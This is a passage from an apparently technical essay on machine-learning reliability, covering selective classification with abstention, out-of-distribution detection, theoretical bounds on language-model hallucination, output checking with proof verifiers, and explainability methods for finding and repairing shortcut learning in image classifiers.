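A model that answers 80 cases out of 100 and gets 4 of those 80 wrong has a coverage of 80 percent and a selective risk of 5 percent. Perfect selective classification means a selective risk of zero, with certainty rather than high probability. This definition leaves open how much coverage a model can keep while meeting it.

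### Learning a single cut-off

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The developer knows that every number above some cut-off is positive and every number below it is negative, but doesn't know the cut-off. In the training data, the highest negative number is 0.41 and the lowest positive one is 0.47, so the cut-off lies between them. Every cut-off in that gap makes 0.2 negative and 0.9 positive, but 0.44 is positive for some cut-offs and negative for others. A model that answers outside the gap and abstains inside it is therefore never wrong.

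Distribution shift cannot make the model wrong, because the reasoning doesn't depend on how likely each number is. Shift affects only coverage, the share of numbers the model answers. If the numbers in deployment are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model answers 94 percent of them. If they all fall between 0.42 and 0.46, it answers none. More training data narrows the gap, which averages about 2/n wide after n evenly spread examples.

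The same strategy of answering only when all the rules that fit the training data agree works for any set of candidate rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can have higher coverage. Suppose another method answered "positive" for 0.44. The same training data could have come from a true cut-off of 0.45, which would make 0.44 negative and the answer wrong, so the method cannot guarantee zero errors.

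The argument's third premise is that the model will be wrong in some new situations. In this example, that is false for the inputs the model answers, because it abstains on every number in the gap, and those are the only numbers whose correct answers its training data don't determine.

### When the assumption is wrong

The guarantee fails if the true rule is not a single cut-off, and the training data may not show that it isn't. In the earlier example of two hospitals, patients sit at points 0 to 11 on a line, and each candidate rule labels everyone below some cut-off ill. The old hospital's patients, at the odd-numbered points, are all healthy, so the cut-off cannot be above 1. A model that answers only when the remaining cut-offs agree would abstain on the new patient at point 0 and label the five at points 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 healthy. If the new hospital's patients are all ill, all five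 answers are wrong.

A single wrong label can also cause errors. If the true cut-off is 0.6 but someone labeled 0.47 as positive, the model will be wrong about everything from 0.47 to 0.6. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) extends abstaining methods for cut-offs to data with random labeling errors. Because any label could be wrong, its guarantee limits the expected number of errors instead of ruling them out.

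For many real tasks, no candidate rule is right every time. In *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017) give a weaker guarantee for these tasks. With high probability, whenever their method answers, it gives the same answer as the best candidate rule. If that rule is wrong about 3 percent of patients, the method may be wrong about them too.

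### Richer sets of rules

Cut-offs are unusually easy to learn. For a list of |F| candidate rules, one of which is right, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that m training examples give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the model answers at least 93 percent of cases, with 95 percent confidence. By a standard result, a model that always answered, using any rule that fits the same data, would have an error rate of at most about 0.1 percent. Eliminating those errors could therefore mean declining to answer up to 7 percent of cases. These are worst-case figures, but for some lists of rules the share of unanswered cases does grow in proportion to the number of rules.

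For an infinite set of rules, coverage can be zero even without distribution shift. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with points on two arcs that bulge toward each other, like )(. The candidate rules are straight lines, and the true rule is a line that passes between the arcs. For any new point, however large the training set, some line fits the data but separates that point from the rest of its arc. The lines that fit therefore never all give a new point the same label, and the model must abstain on every one. Given enough data, an ordinary classifier that picked one line that fits would label nearly all new points correctly.

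*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) uses the star number to identify sets of rules that avoid this problem. The star number is the largest number of points for which the set contains a starting rule and, for each point, another rule that differs from the starting rule at that point but at none of the others. For cut-offs it is 2, because only the nearest point on each side of the cut-off can change alone. For lines in a plane it is infinite. If the star number is finite, the share of cases on which the fitting rules disagree shrinks in proportion to 1/m for every distribution.

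Coverage can still be high when the star number is infinite, if the data are favorable. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that coverage approaches 100 percent for linear classifiers when the data form a finite number of bell-shaped clusters, although the number of examples required for their guarantee grows very quickly with the number of measurements per case.

Deep neural networks are far more flexible than straight lines. A network that can fit random noise can usually fit its training data plus one new X-ray, whether that X-ray is labeled "ill" or "healthy". A model that answered only when all networks fitting the training data agreed would therefore abstain on nearly everything. For the model to answer often enough to be useful, a developer has to assume more about the right rule or accept some errors.

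### Accepting a few errors

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied a model that receives ordinary cases mixed with any number of cases chosen by an opponent. If the model must always answer, the opponent can cause unlimited mistakes even when the rule is a single cut-off, by choosing numbers in the gap between the examples already seen on either side of it. A model that can abstain can limit both its wrong answers on all cases and its abstentions on ordinary ones. If it is given the distribution of ordinary cases, the bound on the total of these errors and abstentions grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of cases, so going from a thousand cases to a million only doubles it.

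The bound allows some errors and holds only under two demanding conditions. Every correct answer, even for the opponent's cases, must follow one rule from the assumed set. The model must also receive the correct answer after each case it answers, but a hospital X-ray classifier often would not receive it.

Another approach uses unlabeled inputs from deployment. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes an algorithm called Rejectron, which searches for classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on the deployment inputs, and abstains where they disagree. Such disagreement can show that the training data don't determine the right answer for an input, but Rejectron can detect this only among the classifiers it considers.

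Most systems compute a single confidence or risk score and abstain when it crosses a threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does this for language models that choose among options. The method is meant to keep the error rate among answered cases below a chosen level, with high probability, as the distribution changes. An error rate of 1 percent might be acceptable to a business, but a system with that rate still gets some answers wrong.

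Abstention helps more when the score is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. If the ranking were perfect, a model with 90 percent accuracy could answer 90 percent of cases without an error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures how far real models fall below this ideal, and attributes the gap partly to limited data and to models that cannot represent the true rule. In experiments reported in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), large gaps came mainly from limited model capacity and inherently ambiguous cases. Temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking, so it did not improve the selection of cases to answer. The agents in the Princeton study were far from the ideal because their stated confidence predicted their success only weakly.

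A model that abstains also leaves the case for someone else to handle. Goel and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car in unfamiliar weather should hand control to its driver. A driverless taxi can call a remote assistant, but the assistant may be wrong too, and the car still has to do something while it waits.

### Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

Developers can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. An out-of-distribution detector scores how closely each input resembles the training data. As *Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains, a selective classifier can use this score to decide when to abstain. Detection is difficult because the training data contain no examples of the unfamiliar inputs that the detector must find.

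In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a method can learn, from familiar data alone, to sort familiar inputs into their classes and flag inputs from any other class. They call this task learnable if, as the data grow, the method's performance approaches that of the best rule available to it, for every distribution under consideration. That rule may still make errors, so a learnable task doesn't guarantee zero errors.

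**If familiar and foreign inputs can overlap, the task is not learnable in general.** Suppose a certain kind of blurry X-ray makes up 10 percent of familiar inputs and 50 percent of foreign ones. If 1 percent of all inputs are foreign, accepting the blurry X-rays causes errors on 0.5 percent of inputs, while flagging them causes errors on 9.9 percent. If 90 percent of inputs are foreign, accepting them causes errors on 45 percent and flagging them on only 1 percent. The best choice depends on how common foreign inputs are, which a model can't learn from familiar data.

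Fang and colleagues prove that the task can still be unlearnable even when no input could belong to both groups. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the task is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, enough data would include every familiar one, and anything else would be foreign. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for this to help in practice.

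**Some narrower settings are learnable.** For familiar data that can come from only a finite number of distributions, Fang and colleagues give a condition that determines exactly when a method can succeed. They conclude that detection is learnable when foreign images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. A chest X-ray classifier could therefore learn to flag vacation photographs, but this result does not show that it could learn to flag X-rays of a rare disease. The researchers also conclude that we should not expect any single detector to work everywhere.

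In the comparison of 56 networks described earlier, a network's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it detected foreign inputs. Even a detector with good scores can be inadequate when foreign inputs are rare. For example, a detector might catch 95 percent of foreign inputs and wrongly flag 5 percent of familiar ones. If one input in a thousand is foreign, then out of a million inputs it will miss 50 foreign ones and flag about 50,000 familiar ones.

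Making a detector of unfamiliar inputs stricter lets fewer wrong predictions through but rejects more correct ones. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models in Instrumentation & Control Systems*, designed a detector to supervise a model that predicts the peak fuel temperature in a nuclear reactor after a coolant pump slows down. The detector rejects predictions for conditions too far from the training data, even if they would have been right. They measure the share of correct predictions that it rejects, called degradation, and the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, called peril. Adjusting the detector to minimize one raises the other. Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar input would miss the model's errors on familiar ones.

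### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by answering "I don't know". When it instead produces a plausible falsehood, researchers call this a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala proved that certain models must hallucinate at a certain rate about arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. For n training documents, with at least 99 percent probability,

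hallucination rate ≥ s − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where s is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, which is also the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. If half of the lunch reports in the training data appear once, about half of all further lunch reports would be missing from the data. A model is calibrated in this setting if its statements are about as frequent as they are in real text. About half of its lunch reports must then be new, and since the data don't show which new reports are true, nearly all of them will be false.

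Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are true and independently drawn, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that false statements vastly outnumber facts. They also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, though they can relax this last assumption. Their bound doesn't imply that models will hallucinate about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. It also doesn't apply to uncalibrated models, and developers often let models lose calibration in the later stages of training.

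In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the bound to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, so a model can't infer it from the answers to other questions. For example, if a model is trained on a billion examples about birthdays, and 20 percent of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 19 percent.

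"Why Language Models Hallucinate" rejects the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what those cover and otherwise output "I don't know", so it would never hallucinate. This doesn't contradict the paper's lower bound on errors, because that bound applies to models that match the frequencies in real text, and this program would not.

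Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Their explanation is plausible, but they support it with this analysis of incentives, not with an experiment showing that different scoring reduces hallucinations.

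They propose that each question state a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p > t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. With 0.75 it costs three (the paper gives two, which doesn't match its own formula), so the guess with a 30 percent chance would lose 1.8 points on average.

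Such scoring would make abstention worthwhile, but it wouldn't make a model error-free. A model can follow a target of 0.9 perfectly and still get nearly one in ten of its answers wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the target approaches 1. A model can follow the target only if it accurately estimates how likely its answers are to be correct.

### Saying something new

Das and Srivastava (2026) asked in *Innovation* whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model's output is a statement not in its training data. A model with no innovation can't hallucinate, because Kalai and Vempala's framework treats all the training data as true. Das and Srivastava proved that a model with any innovation almost certainly has some chance of hallucinating, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data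 alone does not change this.

If at most one unseen statement in a million could be true, their bound implies that, with at least 99 percent probability, at least 99.99 percent of the model's new statements are false. This assumes that true statements are a tiny share of all possible statements and that the training data don't indicate which unseen statements are true. The second assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic. A calculator correctly computes sums that nobody has written down, and language models have produced new mathematical proofs. The theorem therefore applies to facts that a model can't infer, and doesn't establish whether a model can reliably say new things when there is a rule to learn.

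Das and Srivastava also trained very simple language models, which choose each word based on the few words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. Human and AI judges assessed whether each output could be a review, and the share of outputs that failed closely tracked the share that were new. These models can't reason, so the result is weak evidence about modern models, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern ones. They note that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

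### Domains small enough to check completely

If a task has few enough possible cases, developers can test them all so that none are unseen. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible cases, which a computer can test quickly. Each additional input doubles that number. With 60 inputs, testing every case at a rate of a million per second would take more than 36,000 years.

The test also requires the correct answer for every case. Developers who have those answers could store them in a table instead of using a model, although a model may be smaller or faster. If every output matches the correct answer and the model always gives the same output for the same input, the model is perfectly reliable on every possible input, which is the strongest of the three senses.

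This result holds only while the task stays the same. If the answer key contains a mistake, a model that passes the test will reproduce it. If a correct answer changes later, as it can for a question about who the prime minister is, the model becomes wrong even though its inputs haven't changed. A faulty sensor can also send a permitted input that doesn't match the real situation, and the model will then answer for that input instead.

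### Checking each output before release

For some tasks, such as writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a program can check each answer even though nobody could test the model on every question. A system can let a model propose proofs, release only those the checker accepts, and otherwise abstain. If the checker works correctly, every released proof is valid, however unreliable the model is. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the system has a 99.3 percent chance of finding a valid proof within 500 attempts.

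Here the guarantee comes from the proof checker, so it doesn't depend on the training data or the model's confidence. The system may answer fewer problems of a new kind, but it still can't release an invalid proof. People can therefore rely on the proofs it releases even if the model often fails to find one.

Kalai and Vempala similarly argue that there is no statistical reason why errors in summaries and translations must remain when comparing the output with its source can reveal them, because a system can filter them out. A simple program can confirm that a quotation appears in a document. Judging whether a summary is fair is harder, and another language model used to judge it may also make mistakes.

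A slightly imperfect checker can let through many errors when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 1 percent of attempts, and a set of tests accepts every correct program but also 1 percent of incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the tests accept 100 correct programs and 99 incorrect ones, so nearly half of the accepted programs are wrong.

Even a perfect proof checker verifies only the formal statement it receives, so someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses what people wanted to prove. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list, but the formal requirement states only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. The developer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

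A formal statement is much harder to get right for a driverless car than for a famous conjecture. Mathematicians can compare the short formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis with the original without reading the 17 million lines of its proof. A formal requirement to drive safely would have to define the right behavior around roadworks, school buses and police officers, including in situations its writers did not foresee.

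## Using explanations to find and repair faults before use

Even when nobody can write a complete formal requirement for a task, developers can use explainability methods to examine how a model reaches its answers. Explanations may also help people who use or monitor the model after its release, but developers hope to find and repair faults before then. They generate explanations for a trained model's outputs, look for signs that it relies on a shortcut, change the training data or the model, and test it again.

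Testing alone often misses shortcuts because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so the same shortcuts work on both. An explanation might expose a shortcut before the model is used in a situation where that shortcut fails.

### The pneumonia classifier and the hospital markers

The standard example is a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data, so recognizing the hospital helped predict pneumonia. If each hospital supplied half the X-rays, a program that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would reach an AUROC of 0.78 without using any information about the lungs.

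*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the pneumonia classifier as having relied on hospital-specific markers instead of signs of disease. The evidence is partly indirect. Zech and colleagues showed that a separate network could identify the hospital from the pictures, and the classifier did worse in Indiana, as expected if it had used that information. Other differences between the hospitals could also have contributed to the worse performance.

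A developer who noticed the problem could crop out the markers, retrain the classifier and test it at a third hospital. But the classifier could still tell the hospitals apart by any other differences between their X-rays, such as contrast. A more thorough repair is to make pneumonia equally common in both sets of training X-rays, so that recognizing the hospital no longer helps predict pneumonia. But this would require discarding about 98 percent of either Mount Sinai's pneumonia cases or NIH's clear X-rays.

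### Attribution by gradients

An attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For a picture, the scores form a heatmap. The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the model's output f changes when feature xᵢ changes slightly.

Gradients can miss features that matter. Suppose a model adds two features and caps the total at 1, and both features equal 1. A slight change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, although the features account for the whole score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, such as a black picture, and averaging each feature's gradient along a straight path to the real input. It then multiplies each average by the change in that feature. With a baseline of zero, each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each feature gets 0.5, and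 together they add up to the score of 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward through a network. It divides the output score among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share.

### Attribution by Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. For attribution, the players are the n features, and v(S) is the model's average score when only the features in the set S are known and values from other cases fill in the rest. The Shapley value of feature i is

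φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average amount that feature i adds to the score, over all the orders in which the features could become known.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier has two features, a cloudy patch in the lung and a Mount Sinai marker. Its average score is 10 percent when neither is known, 30 percent with only the patch, 40 percent with only the marker, and 80 percent with both. The patch adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after the marker, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The marker adds 30 or 50 points, so its value is 40. The two values add up to the full rise from 10 to 80. The marker contributed more than the patch, which should worry the developer.

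The number of sets of features doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features. SHAP, a widely used software package, therefore usually estimates Shapley values, often from a random sample of sets.

### Concepts and counterfactuals

A heatmap shows where a model's evidence is but not what it is. A bright patch over a face could reflect the shape of the mouth or the color of the skin. Concept explanations address this by testing a property that people can name. The developer collects pictures with and without the property, such as a watermark, and records the network's internal activations for each. A simple classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two groups, and the direction at right angles to the boundary represents the concept. If v is that direction and a is the list of activations for a picture, the model's sensitivity to the concept is

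S = ∇f(a) · v

This is how quickly the score changes as the activations move in the watermark's direction.

A counterfactual explanation is a slightly altered input that changes the model's answer. Delzer and Bender give an example for a smile classifier trained on photographs in which smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. To change the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the software that generates the explanations made the watermark bolder and did not change the mouth. The altered input also has to look realistic. Otherwise the software may produce an adversarial example, whose changes resemble noise and reveal nothing about the concepts the model uses. To prevent this, the software uses an image generator trained on similar pictures.

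### Models simple enough to read

Some models are simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should prefer such models for important decisions. An explanation that matched a complicated model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also argued that simple models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offenses to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use.

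This advice is harder to follow for images, because no one has a short list of rules for reading the pixels of an X-ray. Rudin proposes designing networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, so that a person can inspect the comparisons.

A readable model can still be wrong. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a readable model of pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. Doctors could see the pattern because the model was readable, but they needed to know how hospitals treat patients with asthma to recognize it as a problem.

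### Five ways to repair a shortcut

Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods on image classifiers that had learned strong shortcuts. They used nine datasets based on synthetic squares, photographs of faces, cancer tissue and ovarian follicles. All but the follicle set had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In four of those eight, the shortcut matched the correct label in 98 percent of images; for example, nearly all the cancerous tissue came from one hospital. In the other four, half the images in one class had the shortcut, but few in the other class did. Each rare combination of label and shortcut, such as healthy tissue from the hospital with most of the cancer, had eight training images and two validation images.

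Before repair, the classifier trained on the most skewed cancer data was 99.0 percent accurate on validation images but only 55.3 percent accurate on test images for which the hospital of origin no longer predicted cancer. Developers who relied on the validation score would have thought the classifier was nearly perfect.

Two of the methods, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, don't use explanations. DFR retrains only the network's last layer, and Group DRO concentrates training on groups with many errors. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use concept directions. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates counterfactuals and shows them to a teacher who knows the right answers. If the classifier's answer has changed but the teacher's has not, CFKD adds the picture to the training data with its original label. For example, if adding a bold watermark changes the classifier's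 answer for a face that still isn't smiling, the picture becomes a new training example of "not smiling".

The table gives averages over the nine datasets. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut.

| Method | What it does | Mean accuracy over the four groups (percent) | Accuracy on the worst group (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8 | 35.8 |
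| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high error | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's concept direction from the activations | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalizes sensitivity to that direction during training | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | Adds counterfactuals that changed only the classifier's answer | 84.1 | 63.4 |

The methods that use explanations did better on average, and CFKD had the best mean accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But the comparison favored them in some ways. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second classifier trained on balanced data, so CFKD used information that the original training data lacked. DFR normally uses images held back from the first round of training, but here it had to reuse images that the classifiers had mostly already learned to label correctly. The results are good evidence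 that repair can help, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused the improvement.

Even after the best repair, the classifiers misclassified more than a third of the worst group on average. On one version of the cancer data, CFKD left mean accuracy unchanged at 75.4 percent and lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals but couldn't work out why.

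### Finding the shortcut and checking the repair

Every method except CFKD needs labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and the figures above depend on having them. In practice, the developer would first have to find the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to find it with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters images by their heatmaps. Images that the model classified by a watermark should form a separate cluster from those it classified by the mouth.

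SpRAy worked well for the synthetic squares but produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and the researchers usually had to draw the clusters by hand. In one set of faces, it labeled 30 images as unsmiling people with bold watermarks, but only six fit that description. In the cancer data, it grouped images by a black bar that appeared in a few of them instead of by hospital. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC lowered the follicle classifier's mean accuracy from 72.5 percent before repair to 68.8 percent.

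Testing the repaired model was also difficult. With only two validation images for a group, a classifier that is right about only half of that group still has a one in four chance of getting both images right. A developer who tries many settings is therefore likely to choose one that was just lucky. The model could learn the shortcut because unusual cases were scarce, and that scarcity also makes it hard to tell whether the shortcut is gone.

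A model can also rely on too little evidence without using a shortcut. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that recognizes a swan by one part of its body and fails when that part is hidden. Their method finds the regions whose removal pushes the model toward a wrong answer, blurs them or fills them in, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. They report accuracy gains of 5.7 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 18.0 percent on drawings, paintings and other renderings. Nobody has to identify a shortcut first, but the method assumes that the rest of the picture contains better evidence.

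### Locating a shortcut by comparing models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that looks for a shortcut the developer already suspects. For example, a model that predicts hair color may be using gender. OSCAR compares this model with one trained to predict gender and another trained to predict hair color from more balanced data. It divides the pictures into regions and uses heatmaps from many pictures to rank the regions by their importance to each model.

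OSCAR then calculates a partial correlation. It removes the parts of the suspect model's and the gender model's rankings that the balanced model's ranking can predict, then measures how closely the remainders match. A high value means that the suspect model differs from the balanced one by relying on the regions that reveal gender.

The researchers trained a hair-color model on 10,000 photographs of faces, in which all but 25 of the blond people were women and all but 25 of the others were men. The partial correlation was about 0.96 for ResNet50, a standard network. It fell below zero as the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, which suggests that it tracks reliance on the shortcut. The regions responsible included the lower part of the face.

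They then reduced the influence of those regions when the model classified new pictures. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.8 to 74.8 percent. Shuffling the same adjustments to other places gave an average of only 21.1 percent, so the location mattered. A second network improved less, from 17.2 to 38.0 percent. On chest X-rays, where sex was the shortcut for detecting fluid around the lungs, one network's accuracy rose only from 25.9 to 30.3 percent and the other's fell from 34.6 to 33.4 percent. Signs of a patient's sex may be spread over the whole X-ray, which would leave no small region to suppress.

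Developers will rarely have the knowledge and data these researchers had. They need to suspect the right shortcut and know which pictures contain it. They also need balanced data to train the comparison model, and that model could often replace the faulty one. The researchers used three quarters of a balanced test set to choose the strength of the adjustment and measured the result on the rest. Still, OSCAR can show whether an imbalance is harmful, so developers need not discard data to correct a harmless one.

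The study also illustrates the difference between a model containing information and using it. A simple classifier could identify gender from the hair-color model's internal activations with an AUROC of 0.98, and from the balanced model's with an AUROC of 0.97, even though the balanced model did much better on the worst group.

### A useful feature that contains no information about the answer

An attribution can correctly identify what a model uses and still mislead. Suppose a developer wants to estimate z, the density of a patient's lung, but the scanner adds a random amount of brightness, d, to the whole picture. The model receives the brightness of the lung, x₁ = z + d, and the brightness of an empty corner, x₂ = d. The best rule is

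x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z

If the density is 5 and the scanner adds 3, the model receives 8 from the lung and 3 from the corner, and correctly answers 5. The corner's weight of −1 is as large in magnitude as the lung's weight of 1, although the corner alone is useless for estimating density. The corner is a suppressor, a feature the model uses to cancel noise in another feature.

Gradient attribution gives the two features equal importance, and Shapley values also give the corner a large share. If z and d are independent and vary by the same amount, and the calculation varies each feature separately, the corner's typical Shapley value is about 71 percent of the lung's. A developer who mistook the corner for a shortcut and removed it would make a perfect model much worse, because the best linear rule based on the lung alone leaves half the variation in density unexplained.

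*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the answer. That is sensible for a scientist looking for signs of disease. But the corner matters for reliability, because the model's answers would be wrong if a new scanner brightened the lung but not the corner.

### Heatmaps that highlight whatever stands out

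A more basic problem is that a heatmap may depend more on the picture than on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Heatmaps from some methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned. Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which OSCAR uses by default.

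Clark and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can identify a shortcut. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the shortcut condition, 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition, half of the pictures of each animal had it, so it didn't indicate which animal was shown. In the last condition, no training picture had a watermark. They then applied five attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark.

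The networks in the shortcut condition had clearly learned to use the watermark, since their AUROC was 0.92 on pictures similar to the training set and 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was uninformative. But their heatmaps hardly differed from those of networks trained in the balanced condition. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, and whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained at most 3 percent. The methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks that had never been trained on one.

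The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained model. When the researchers reversed how brightness was coded as numbers, so that dark pixels had high values, two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. The networks trained with the reversed coding were about equally accurate, and the pictures had not changed.

This casts doubt on a famous success for explanations, in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark really was a shortcut, but LRP might have highlighted it even if it hadn't been one. The study shows that a bright area on a heatmap is weak evidence of a shortcut until the developer changes that area and sees whether the model's accuracy or answers change. It covers one type of network and relatively simple tasks, so it doesn't show that every heatmap is useless.

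The successful repairs are consistent with this finding. CFKD relies on changes that alter the classifier's answer, and a teacher checks those changes. OSCAR compares heatmaps from several models on the same pictures, which should cancel some of the effect of features that merely stand out. SpRAy, which relies most directly on the heatmaps, was the least reliable step in the reproducibility study.

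### Explanations that change from run to run

If two equally accurate versions of a model have different explanations, a developer may repair a fault in one that the other never had. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) measured how often explanations differ between versions of models that predict how companies ship goods. The researchers retrained each type of model 20 times and listed the five features that SHAP ranked as most important each time. They scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of features in both by the number in either, so two lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67.

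The average overlap was 0.80 for a model built from decision trees and 0.38 for a basic neural network. Between different types of model, it was 0.44, about the score for two five-feature lists that share three features, even though the models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. Correlations between the full rankings of 47 features were much higher, at 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because the models agreed about the many features that hardly mattered.

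Some of this instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this case, no feature ranking based on a single model can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income are about equally useful for predicting whether someone will repay a loan. A trained model may rely more on income, and after retraining it may rely more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must then change too, so it isn't stable. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, so it can't avoid the change by calling them tied. Averaging over many trained models gives a stable result, but only by reporting a tie. That is useful for understanding the data, but less so for a developer who has to repair the one model that will go into use.

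Explanations can vary even when the model stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that the main reasons listed for a confident credit decision can change substantially when the same software is run again, partly because SHAP relies on random samples. Different explanation methods can also disagree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues that found practitioners had no reliable way to resolve such disagreements.

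Stability alone does not make an explanation method useful. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores a method as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in its explanations after a small change to the input, the data or the model. A method that gives the same explanation for every case gets a perfect score of 1, even though users learn nothing about any individual case from it.

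### Whether a feature will stay informative

A sound explanation can show that a model uses a feature, but not whether the feature will remain informative in deployment. In the follicle data, for example, the task is to decide whether an ovarian follicle has begun to grow. Most growing follicles are large and most others are small, so a classifier that used only size would be right about 1,235 of the 1,507 follicles, or 82 percent. A counterfactual explanation could show that the classifier relies on size, but not that this is a mistake, because size does predict the answer in these data. Biologists know that the proper criterion is the number of cell layers, and that a large follicle may not have begun to grow.

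The same applies to a hospital marker on an X-ray, which would remain informative if the classifier stayed at the same two hospitals and their mix of patients never changed. Someone has to know where the classifier will be used next, and that a piece of metal in the corner has nothing to do with pneumonia. This knowledge comes from the teacher in CFKD and, in OSCAR, from the person who decides that hair color should not depend on gender. If the expert makes the same mistake as the model, the repair will not correct it.

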